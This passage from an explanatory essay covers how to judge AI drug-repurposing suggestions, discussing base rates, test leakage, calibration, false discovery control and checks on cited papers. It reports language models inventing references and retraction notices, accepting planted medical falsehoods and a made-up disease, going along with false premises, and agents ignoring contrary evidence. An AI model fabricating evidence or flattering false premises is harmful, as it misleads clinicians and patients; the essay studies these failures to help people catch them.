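This function converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so a score near 1 only means that x was large. The software was trained on known treatments and on sampled pairs that stood in for false ones. If there was one sampled pair for each known treatment, the score applies to a mixture in which half of all pairs are true, and a score of 0.995 means odds of 199 to 1. If only 1 pair in 10,000 is true, the odds fall to 199 to 9,999, a probability of about 2%. This assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mixture, which would need its own test.

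### How an evaluation can flatter a system

Developers often test their software on data in which true pairs are common. In *HGTDR*, Gharizadeh, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) hid most of the known treatments in a graph, added an equal number of random drug–disease pairs and counted those as false. Their model had an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.946. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and the AUPRC averages it over all thresholds, so the result depends on the share of true pairs in the test. When half the pairs are true, guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.5. On such a test, the imaginary system with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 99.9%, compared with 7.4% on the full matrix.

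Gharizadeh and colleagues left out drugs and diseases with no known treatment links, because a model can score well by learning that these never match anything. This made their test harder, but still far easier than searching the whole matrix.

A similar problem can affect tests on people. TxGNN's team asked 12 doctors, researchers and pharmacists to judge 16 of its predictions. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 79% when they could see the software's explanations. But 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so a participant who agreed with everything would have scored 75%. Agreeing with everything would score far lower on a real list of suggestions, where a much smaller share would be correct.

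Counting untested pairs as false also causes errors in the other direction, because a model is penalized for ranking a real but undiscovered treatment highly. Since few random pairs are true, this error is usually much smaller than the one caused by an unrealistic mixture. Polanco and Newman exploited it, using the measured performance to put limits on how many treatments their network might be missing.

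AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, but a model with a high AUROC can still rank candidates poorly at the top of its list. In one test of drug-gene links in *VitaGraph* (2025), a model had an AUROC of 0.88 but put the right answer first only 5% of the time. Polanco and Newman's best AUROC was above 0.95, and another of their methods had an average precision almost a thousand times better than chance, but chance is very low here. If they had hidden one treatment in ten, for instance, chance would be about 0.02%, and a thousand times that is about 20%.

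In *Evaluating the performance of drug-repurposing technologies*, Schuler, Falls and colleagues (2021) recommend measures that give a system a higher score for ranking true pairs near the top. One of them, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives each true pair less credit the further down the list it appears. They also show how easily a comparison with chance can go wrong. For the first version of their own platform, CANDO, they had reported an accuracy of 11.8% against 0.2% for a random control, or 59 times as high. For a later version, when they better understood how well random guessing performs, they reported 12.8% against 2.2%, or about six times as high.

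The most misleading practice is to search the literature for support for a system's top suggestions and treat it as confirmation. Gharizadeh and colleagues searched medical studies for support for their ten best predictions and described the results as promising. *Drug repositioning pipeline integrating community analysis in drug-drug similarity networks* (Colibăşanu, Groza and colleagues, 2025) also counts such support in its accuracy figure. The team's software grouped similar drugs and gave each group a label. According to databases, 53.4% of the drugs matched their group's label. An automated literature search found support for another 20.2%, bringing the reported overall accuracy to 73.6%. The remaining 26.4% became the repurposing candidates.

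A determined search of PubMed will find some support for many pairs. A count of supported suggestions therefore means little unless the searcher also checks random pairs in the same way, without knowing which pairs came from the software, and counts the papers that report no effect or harm. If the search finds support for 80% of the top suggestions and 60% of random pairs, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. The supporting papers may also be ones the software learned from.

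### Hiding the future

Most evaluations hide some known treatments at random and ask the software to recover them, but the remaining data contain plenty of clues to the hidden ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of SSRIs, a family of antidepressants that also treat obsessive–compulsive disorder. A model that has learned that an SSRI treats depression can easily suggest it for obsessive–compulsive disorder. The graph may also contain papers written because the treatment worked. Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera (2026) point out in *THBKG* that scoring a decision from 2016 on a graph from 2026 gives the model ten years of evidence that nobody had at the time.

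The remedy is a time split, in which developers hide everything after a chosen date, as in time slicing. This requires dates, which treatment databases often lack. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) used a time split for links between drugs and proteins but a random one for treatments, because its source doesn't date them. The authors acknowledge that the random split risks leakage and an inflated result.

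*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. In the experiment, six open language models predicted which proteins would enter their first clinical trial as drug targets for a given disease in the following year. A very simple rule, which counts how many related diseases each protein has already had trials for, had an AUROC of 0.754. Without any graph, the models scored between about 0.72 and 0.77. Giving them a knowledge graph from before that year made almost no difference, but giving them the newest graph raised five of the six well above the simple rule, to as much as 0.94.

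For most of the correct proteins, the evidence that the models received from the newest graph included the trial they were supposed to predict. The study concerned drug targets rather than drugs. Its models were also fairly small and answered without reasoning step by step. Stronger models might make better use of the older evidence, but this leak would inflate their scores at least as much.

Tests that split the literature by date can still leave out unrelated pairs, which means they can't measure false positives. *BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of language-model agents on biological relationships published after a cut-off date and reported a precision of 0.82 to 0.90. Every pair with no relationship had been removed, so the agents only had to classify real links as positive or negative. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) built its test only from published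 links, using 177 involving diabetes that appeared in leading journals in 2024. A system could do well on either test and still often predict links between unrelated things.

### Hiding the disease: TxGNN's benchmark

A time split doesn't show how well a system works for diseases with no treatments, where patients most need suggestions. Developers test this with a zero-shot test, which involves removing all known drugs for some diseases from the training data and checking whether the model can find them.

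Huang and colleagues ran both an ordinary random split and several zero-shot tests, comparing TxGNN with eight other methods.

| Test | What the team hid | TxGNN's result for treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Some drug–disease pairs | AUPRC 0.913, against 0.873 for the next best |
| Zero-shot, random diseases | Every drug for the chosen diseases | AUPRC 19.0% higher than the next best |
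| Zero-shot, whole disease areas | Every drug for a group of related diseases, and some of their biological links | AUPRC 0.5% to 59.3% higher, 25.7% on average |

For contraindications, TxGNN was about level with the best rival on the random split and 23.9% ahead on the zero-shot test with random diseases. The abstract gives larger zero-shot gains, 49.2% for treatments and 35.1% for contraindications, and the team doesn't reconcile the two sets in the main text. All of these gains are relative, so a 19% improvement could be a rise from 0.50 to about 0.60. Because the team sampled the false pairs, none of the figures gives the share of true pairs among TxGNN's top suggestions for a real disease.

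The zero-shot results are still more impressive, because the older methods got much worse on these tests. TxGNN uses information from similar diseases. For a disease with no links of its own, 90% of the description that the model uses comes from diseases with overlapping genes, symptoms and other features, compared with about 20% for a well-connected disease. This is sensible, but it means that the score for a very rare disease largely reflects data about other diseases. A reviewer should find out which diseases those are and whether they resemble the rare one in ways that matter for treatment.

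The team also tried TxGNN on ten drugs that the FDA had approved after the model's data ended. It ranked two of them in the top 5% of 7,957 drugs for the disease, which is a list of about 400. Random ranking would put at least two of ten there about 9% of the time, so this is a weak result from a very small test. But I think it is the most informative result in the paper, because the test comes closest to what a user wants the software to do.

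### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes. For example, about 20% of the suggestions it puts at 20% should turn out to be true. A system can rank suggestions well without being calibrated. Dividing every score by ten would make its probabilities ten times smaller but leave the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. It sorts predictions into bands, then plots the average stated probability in each band against the share that came true. A calibrated system produces points along the diagonal, and an overconfident one produces points below it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) has a striking example from mathematics. A language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems, then tried to solve them. These are the four main bands:

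| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |

The model predicted it would solve 62% of the problems but solved 10%. It ranked the problems quite well (AUROC 0.714), and the success rate rises from band to band. Someone with this table could use the model sensibly by reading "80%" as roughly "one in three", but the stated figure alone would be badly misleading.

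Two numbers can sum up such a diagram. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of predictions in each band. For the mathematics problems it comes to about 0.51. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it isn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)².

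Lower is better. Suppose there are ten suggestions, of which one is true, and three systems score them.

| System | Probability given to the true one | Probability given to each false one | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything the base rate | 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Ranks perfectly, but far too high | 80% | 60% | 0.328 | 1 |
| Ranks perfectly, at sensible levels | 46% | 6% | 0.032 | 1 |

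For the middle system, the sum is (0.2² + 9 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.328. It ranks the true suggestion first, but its probabilities are so far off that it scores much worse than the system that gives every suggestion the same probability.

Each measure has a trap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that giving every answer the average success rate produces a calibration error of zero while separating nothing. The Brier score is hard to interpret when outcomes are lopsided, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns. In the matrix of 75 million pairs, a program that gave every pair a probability of zero would have a Brier score of 0.0001, which looks superb. The useful comparison is with a constant forecast at the base rate:

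skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast).

A skill of zero means the system adds nothing to the base rate, and a negative skill means people would do better to ignore its probabilities. The mathematics model had a Brier score of 0.351, while always answering 10% would have scored about 0.09.

### Picking from the top of the list

A system can be calibrated on average and still overestimate its top suggestions. Suppose 10,000 pairs each have a 5% chance of being true. A noisy model gives 9,000 of them a probability of 4% and, by chance, gives the other 1,000 a probability of 14%. Its average forecast is 5%, which is correct, but anyone who takes the top 1,000 will expect 140 true pairs and get about 50.

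When people rank pairs by a noisy estimate, the pairs at the top tend to be those whose estimates erred upward. The effect gets worse with more candidates, and also if the developers try several models and keep the most exciting list. To detect it, they have to measure calibration among the top picks of a fresh test set, since the average over all pairs will hide it.

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate of the list as a whole. The standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, starts with a p-value for each pair, meaning the chance that a false pair would score at least as high. The user picks a tolerable share of false positives, q, and sorts the m pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest. The method then finds the last position k at which

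p-value ≤ q × k / m,

and selects everything down to that position. Under suitable conditions, no more than a share q of the selected pairs will be false on average.

The p-values have to come from somewhere, and conformal methods can supply them without assuming that the model is any good. They compare each new pair with n pairs that people already know to be false:

p-value = (1 + number of known-false pairs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

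Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès combined the two ideas in 2023 and applied them to drug discovery, among other problems. With their method, a poor model leads to a short or empty list instead of one full of errors.

Applying this to the whole matrix is harder. If somebody wants to select 7,500 pairs out of 75 million and accepts that 20% of those selected will be false, the p-values must be no larger than 0.2 × 7,500 / 75,000,000, or 0.00002. With n pairs that are known to be false, the smallest p-value the formula can produce is 1 / (n + 1), so the method needs about 50,000 such pairs. They must also resemble the new candidates. Pairs that have failed in trials don't, because somebody had a reason to test them. Random untested pairs are plentiful, but most are implausible, so scoring higher than them is weak evidence for a candidate. A short list of candidates for one disease requires far fewer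 known false pairs.

Conformal methods can also produce a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 95% of the time. This guarantee is almost useless if it covers all pairs together, because calling every pair false would be right 99.99% of the time. It has to hold for the true pairs separately, and the method may then need to keep a very long list to miss no more than 5% of them.

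### When a language model states its own confidence

People often ask a chatbot how sure it is, and its stated confidence is fairly well calibrated on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The models got 85% to 91% of the questions right. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest calibration error even though it was the second most accurate model.

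The error depended even more on the subject of the question than on the model. It averaged 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A single figure for all of medicine would hide the difference between subjects.

Other studies also found that higher accuracy doesn't always mean better calibration. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the confidence that models stated with the probability they assigned internally to their chosen answer. The internal probability, which most chatbot users can't see, was better for every model.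 The gap was small for the best model, GPT-4o, which had a Brier score of 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for the internal probability.

Exam questions, unlike treatment suggestions, have right answers that somebody already knows. These models find them nearly nine times in ten, so a model that routinely states 90% confidence will look well calibrated. If it gives the same 90% to suggestions of which one in twenty is true, its confidence will be 85 percentage points too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that even the best models tested were overconfident despite low accuracy on clinical problems designed to expose inflexible reasoning.

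*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to judging a new suggestion. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to 2026 into forecasting questions and tested six models on advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 did best at picking which of four mechanisms would lead to an advance, choosing correctly 79% of the time. Its stated confidence also closely matched its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.033.

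All six models did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether a claimed result would occur. Always answering "no" would have beaten all of them. They were also overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31. In one example, GPT-5.4 rated as unlikely a true claim that researchers would find a certain way to strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening side effects. It then rated an altered, false version of the claim as more likely than not.

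These results fit the history of literature-based discovery very well. The models were much better at recognising a good mechanism than at predicting whether it would work. People given the same evidence as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model, so the task wasn't hopeless. But that comparison covered only 100 advances in AI research and used an old model. Newer models are now in use and may do better. Until somebody tests them on questions of this kind, I would treat a chatbot's stated confidence in new treatments as a rough ranking at best.

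### A probability of what?

Every figure so far depends on what counts as true, and evaluations use very different definitions.

| What counts as true | Who has used it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A later paper reports the link | Yang and colleagues | The paper may be wrong, or the link may be harmful |
| Somebody registers a trial | Siu and colleagues | The trial may fail, and fashionable targets get more trials |
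| Doctors already prescribe the drug for the disease | Huang and colleagues | Doctors may be mistaken, or the patients may take it for something else |
| A regulator approves the use | Huang and colleagues | A cheap old drug that works may never find a sponsor |
| A randomised trial finds a benefit that patients would notice | Nobody, for a full list of suggestions | Most pairs will never get such a trial |

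The probability can vary several-fold depending on how success is defined and which pairs are counted. In the THBKG study, a target–disease pair counted as a success if someone registered a phase III trial, the large final stage of testing, within three years of the first phase II trial. Only 9.3% of the test pairs succeeded, compared with 22.8% of the training pairs, largely because many of the later pairs hadn't yet had their full three years. The ten best-ranked pairs in each area of medicine advanced at more than four times the rate of the rest. If the rest advanced at about 9%, the best-ranked pairs would have advanced at around 40%. That is the probability of reaching a phase III trial, and many drugs that reach one fail.

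A clinician or patient needs the last definition in the table. The probability should be the chance that a well-run randomised trial would find that the drug, at a stated dose, improves a stated outcome by a worthwhile amount in patients like this one, compared with what they would otherwise receive. For magnesium and migraine, that might be the chance that 600 mg a day for 12 weeks would prevent at least one more attack a month than a placebo in adults with frequent migraines. This definition makes sense even if nobody runs the trial, and writing it out shows any gap between what the software's developers measured and what the patient wants to know. Harm needs a separate estimate, because a drug with a 10% chance of helping may be worth trying if it is as safe as magnesium but not if it damages the liver.

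## Checking the papers behind a suggestion

Most suggestions come with references, and reading them is an easy way to rule out bad ideas. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots do this job in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*. They gave eight language models 17 causal claims about conditions common in people with diabetes, for example that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims true and six false. Each model had to classify each claim as supported or unsupported by published research and, if supported, supply three papers with links, abstracts and exact quotations.

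Most of the models accepted all 11 true claims, but each rejected only one to three of the six false ones, a specificity of 0.17 to 0.50. Llama-4-Maverick did best, with 14 of 17 right. It accepted every true claim and half of the false ones, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If a suggestion starts with a 7.4% chance of being true, like the flagged pairs in the imaginary matrix, that "yes" raises the chance to about 14%. GPT-4o also rejected three false claims, but it missed five true ones, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

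The references were worse. Even Gemini Pro, which had the best record, cited 48 papers of which only 28 (58%) existed. None of Mistral's 46 existed. Llama-4-Maverick judged the claims themselves most accurately, but of the 42 papers it cited, six existed and one supported the claim, so a model can evidently reach the right answer and still make up the evidence for it.

The study included only six false claims, so the 95% confidence interval for its specificity of 50% runs from about 12% to 88%, and the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.5. Each model was told to imagine that it was "trying to provide evidence for" the claim, which encourages a yes answer. The models are also old, and newer ones with web search would probably do better. But the claims were about common conditions with a large literature, and a new use for a drug may be harder to judge.

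Somebody therefore has to check the papers. The checks below start with whether a paper exists, because the others are pointless if it doesn't.

| Check | What to do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does each paper exist? | Match the title, authors and identifier in an index | Software, with a person to look at near-matches |
| Does it report what the system claims? | Compare direction, species, dose, population and outcome | Software can find the passage, but a clinician or pharmacologist has to judge it |
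| Has anyone retracted or questioned it? | Search a retraction database and open the journal's own page | Software for formal notices, a specialist for other criticism |
| Are the papers independent? | Trace each finding to the patients, animals or cells behind it | Software can match trial numbers, but a specialist has to read the methods |
| Did anyone look for contrary evidence? | Search separately for harm, null results and unpublished trials | A medical librarian, with software to help |

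### Does each paper exist?

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half of the prompts. When it answered, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time.

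Even when the paper was real, the details were often wrong. The models nearly always got the journal and year right, but they listed the authors correctly in only 52% of these references. Typically they kept the real first author and invented the others. Some responses gave a real title with another paper's identifier, such as the title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

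The link and the title therefore both have to lead to the same paper. Topaz and colleagues checked this without using a language model. Their software compared each title with four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and a person reviewed every close match. Anyone can do the same by hand in a minute or two. Even if the paper exists, wrong co-authors suggest that the model wrote the reference from memory and may have described the findings from memory too.

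These rates apply to models without web search. Access to web search should considerably reduce how often a model makes up references. The passages were also unusual, since 50 of the 69 came from published papers in which the team had already found a made-up reference.

Published papers contain invented references too, though far fewer. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that an audit of 2.5 million open-access papers, also led by Topaz, found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

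The true figures are probably higher. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and didn't estimate how many fakes it missed. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is a problem because busy clinicians are most likely to turn to reviews. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works. A reviewer who relies on a published summary should look up the references that support the suggestion.

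### Does the paper report what the system claims?

A real paper on the right topic may still not support the suggestion. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that gather studies for meta-analyses, notes that a search for relevant papers can't ensure that they have the right population, study design, comparison or outcome. The reviewer should write out the claim in full, including the drug, dose, route, patients, comparison and intended outcome, and then record the same details from the paper.

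The early suggestions show why these details matter. The evidence for taking arginine by mouth came from studies that infused it, some of the evidence for magnesium in migraine came from studies in rats, and the letter about indomethacin in Alzheimer's disease was a warning.

A quick test is to ask the system for the exact sentence that supports its claim, then search for that sentence in the paper. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a genuine supporting quotation for 7 of the 17 real papers it cited. The other seven models gave two in total. Software can run this search but can't determine whether a genuine sentence supports the claim. Topaz and colleagues left that question out of their test because it needs expert review.

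The reviewer should read the whole paper, because abstracts often leave out the dose, the number of patients who dropped out or the fact that the encouraging result wasn't the one the study set out to measure. It also helps to note whether the paper reports an experiment or only an association, as Ahmed and colleagues did for papers that didn't support the claim.

### Has anyone retracted or questioned it?

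A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, whether because of honest error or fraud. The retraction doesn't automatically remove those findings from a knowledge graph that already includes them, or from a language model trained on the paper.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three language models without internet access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The journals had retracted all the papers at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models still described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They gave the same answer for 99.9% of sound papers, so an answer of "not retracted" lowers the odds of a retraction by only 12% to 18%.

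Asking a second model helps little. All three models missed the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The models rarely called a sound paper retracted, but when they did, they could invent a detailed retraction notice. They were also useless for finding errors. When asked whether papers contained "clear errors", all three answered yes for most of them, and one did so for at least 97% of papers in every journal. Thelwall checked the claimed errors in 30 papers and found that some claims were wrong, others identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point, and two were plausible but too complex to settle.

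Models with more access to the literature do better, though not reliably. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about 60% of those. Grok 3 relied on one in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 answers. The questions asked for the study that had reached each conclusion, which steered the models towards retracted work. But in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) also asked nine free tools for ordinary topic overviews. Retracted papers often appeared in these without a warning, and several tools had error rates above 40%.

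AI products that search the web vary a great deal in how they handle retracted papers. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* reports a test with a single retracted paper. The "deep research" modes from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity flagged the retraction, while several specialised academic tools summarised the paper without mentioning it had been retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* warns that a summary table can present a retracted study's results with no mark beside them, even though the linked PDF has "retracted" stamped across every page.

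Looking the paper up directly avoids most of these problems. The Retraction Watch database is free and searchable by identifier, PubMed labels retracted papers, and some reference managers check a whole library automatically. The reviewer should also check the journal's page for corrections and expressions of concern, which are public warnings from an editor that a paper may be unreliable. Scientists comment on published work on the website PubPeer, and complaints often appear there long before a journal acts. A specialist needs to judge those complaints, because some are trivial and others invalidate the paper.

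The reviewer should do the same for the studies that a cited paper depends on. A meta-analysis can remain in print, unmarked, after a journal has retracted one of its trials. Repeating the search just before anyone acts on the suggestion is worthwhile because a retraction can come years after publication, as happened with a trial of leucovorin for autism.

### Are the papers independent?

Several papers can rest on one observation, or on none. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed this by inventing "bixonimania", supposedly a discolouration of the eyelids caused by screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she mentioned the disease in blog posts and put out two spoof preprints (papers that nobody has reviewed). The text said that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements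 thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false information about bixonimania anyway, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbot suggested it only after ruling out more likely conditions. Then a peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited the spoof and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. She thinks this made the models treat it as better established. Anyone counting sources would now include a paper from a respectable journal, although there is still no evidence from patients.

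The same thing happens in a less extreme form with real data. Suppose three studies each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 27, which raises a 7.4% chance to 68%. If all three analyse the same patients, the combined ratio is closer to 3, which raises the chance to only about 19%.

To check whether several papers describe the same patients, the reviewer can list each paper's trial registration number, hospital, recruitment dates, authors and any shared database. Two papers that match on most of these probably describe the same people. Reviews and meta-analyses add no new patients, so the reviewer should trace their claims back to the original studies and count each study once. Software can match registration numbers and authors' names. When papers draw on hospital records without a registration number, someone has to read the methods closely and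 may need to write to the authors.

Different laboratories can also repeat the same mistake. Ten papers from ten countries may all report positive results for curcumin because it tends to give false readings. A program that matches names would miss this shared error.

### Did anyone look for contrary evidence?

The wording of a question can influence the answer. Developers train language models to be helpful, and *When helpfulness backfires* examines how this can lead them to go along with false medical premises. A neutral question, such as "What happened to patients with this disease who took this drug?", is better than a request for evidence that the drug works. A separate search for evidence that the drug doesn't work or does harm should follow.

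Language models are also poor at rejecting false claims that sound medical. A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether models would accept falsehoods planted in hospital discharge notes and other texts. Accounts of its size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* has similar figures. All three report that models could not reliably recognise falsehoods in familiar clinical language. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, models were more likely to accept a false claim that appealed to authority. Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions.

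An agent may even find the contrary evidence and then ignore it. *DRNoise* (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which search over many steps and write a report, by adding a plausible document that conflicted with the right answer. One such document often misled an agent, sometimes after the agent had retrieved the evidence that should have settled the question. Stronger verification recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The reviewer should therefore open the sources that an agent found but didn't use, if the tool lists them.

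More often, the agent never finds the papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents retrieved 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and newer agents reached at most 25%. The rate may be different for medical questions. But if an agent has a 25% chance of finding any given paper, and three papers report that a drug failed, it will miss all three about 42% of the time. In that case, "no contrary evidence found" is very weak evidence that none exists.

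A medical librarian can do much better with an ordinary search of PubMed and Embase. The search should use every name for the drug and the disease and leave out words such as "benefit" or "improve". It should also cover trial registers such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where a trial that stopped early or finished years ago without published results is a warning sign. Checking registers partly makes up for a limitation that Freeman and colleagues acknowledge in their own software, which misses unpublished negative results. These missing results distort the evidence most when only a few abstracts are available, as is normal for a new suggestion. The librarian should record the date, databases and exact search terms so that others can repeat the search.

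### Tools that tie each step to a source

Some newer systems show which source supports each step of their reasoning. This makes checking faster, and some evidence suggests it also makes the claims more cautious. *HypoKG* (Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar, 2026) used 550 paths through a knowledge graph, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease. Six language models wrote hypotheses about the connection, sometimes given the whole path and sometimes only its two ends. Other language models then graded the hypotheses on five criteria, each worth up to 5 points.

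Hypotheses written from only the two ends of a path scored higher overall, averaging 16.7 out of 25 compared with 15.1 for the better of two prompts that included the path. Including the path improved the score on one criterion, whether the strength of the claim matched the evidence, from 2.58 to 2.81. Three human experts graded a sample of 55 paths without knowing which version they were reading, and their scores on this criterion differed much more, at 2.11 without the path and 3.48 with it. In 50 of the 55 cases, all three found speculative leaps in the version written without the path.

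The models did use the path, because their scores on this criterion fell by about 0.8 when the team shuffled the middle steps. But the less supported versions scored higher overall, so picking suggestions by how good they sound is risky. The study didn't test whether any of the hypotheses was true. The experts judged only about 40% of the paths to be directly supported at every step, so a full path isn't necessarily sound.

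*HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to follow chains of papers, each building on the last, and to detect when an irrelevant paper had replaced one of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged about 0.85 on this task, 22 percentage points higher than before training. Simple text matching would have failed, because neighbouring papers were almost equally similar in sound chains (0.988) and broken ones (0.987).

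The model was much worse at identifying the paper that broke the chain, with an F1 score of about 0.30, so a reviewer can use it to detect a broken chain but usually not to find the paper responsible. Training only slightly improved how well the model's explanations matched the papers, from 0.305 to 0.327 on sound chains, and the trained model scored higher than 0.327 on some of the broken ones. Its training labels came from a larger language model that agreed with human experts only 63% of the time.

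SKiM-GPT, the program from Freeman and colleagues, shows the abstracts behind each score. It correctly sorted 19 of the 20 strongest hits from a breast cancer search, accepting 16 real links between a drug, a gene and the disease and rejecting three false ones. It failed on "SLN", a gene name that cancer papers also use for a sentinel lymph node. In a separate comparison, it processed 159 abstracts in about 14 minutes for $8.62, while a human expert needed more than eight hours.

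In the most revealing test, the team gave the program invented abstracts reporting that 20 approved breast cancer drugs didn't help patients. The program then strongly supported the hypothesis that they don't. The designers wanted this, since the score should come from the supplied papers and not from the model's memory. But an invented or retracted abstract will also count toward the score, so checks that the papers exist and haven't been retracted have to come first.

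Breast cancer is also an easy case, with thousands of papers and many approved drugs. *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI* compared four language models and ten ways of prompting them, then tested the best combinations on 10 benchmark cases and 30 others from biological pathways. Accuracy was significantly higher on the benchmark cases. A developer's accuracy figure for well-known treatments is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the same tool will be on unfamiliar ones.

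## Testing whether a reported link is causal

A drug may not be the reason that people who take it get a disease less often, even if every paper behind the suggestion reports that pattern. The papers may all exist, match the claim and describe different patients, but still share a flaw, as the curcumin papers did, that more studies of the same kind would not remove.

The most familiar shared flaw is confounding, where a shared cause makes two things move together when neither causes the other. Suppose that some trait multiplies the risk of a disease by r, and that a share p₁ of the drug's users and a share p₀ of non-users have it. Even if the drug does nothing, the users' risk compared with the non-users' will be

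apparent risk ratio = [1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)].

If a trait doubles the risk of an outcome and occurs in 40% of users and 20% of non-users, users will appear to have a 17% higher risk (1.4 / 1.2) even if use has no effect. Many published links are no larger than this.

| Problem | How it creates a false link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Something else causes both | Coffee drinkers get more lung cancer because more of them smoke |
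| Confounding by indication | The reason for taking the drug affects the outcome | Users of heartburn drugs get more cancer of the gullet because chronic heartburn itself raises the risk |
| Reverse causation | The disease comes first | Thin older people seem more prone to dementia because early dementia makes people lose weight |
| Immortal time bias | Patients have to survive for a while to count as treated | Heart transplant patients seemed to outlive those still waiting, partly because they had lived long enough to get a heart |
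| Publication bias | Journals publish the positive results | Published antidepressant trials looked 94% positive, against 51% when regulators counted them all |

A program that extracts "drug X is associated with less of disease Y" from an abstract records the same relation whether or not the drug caused the difference. Someone has to look for studies designed to rule out other explanations.

### Emulating a trial in health records

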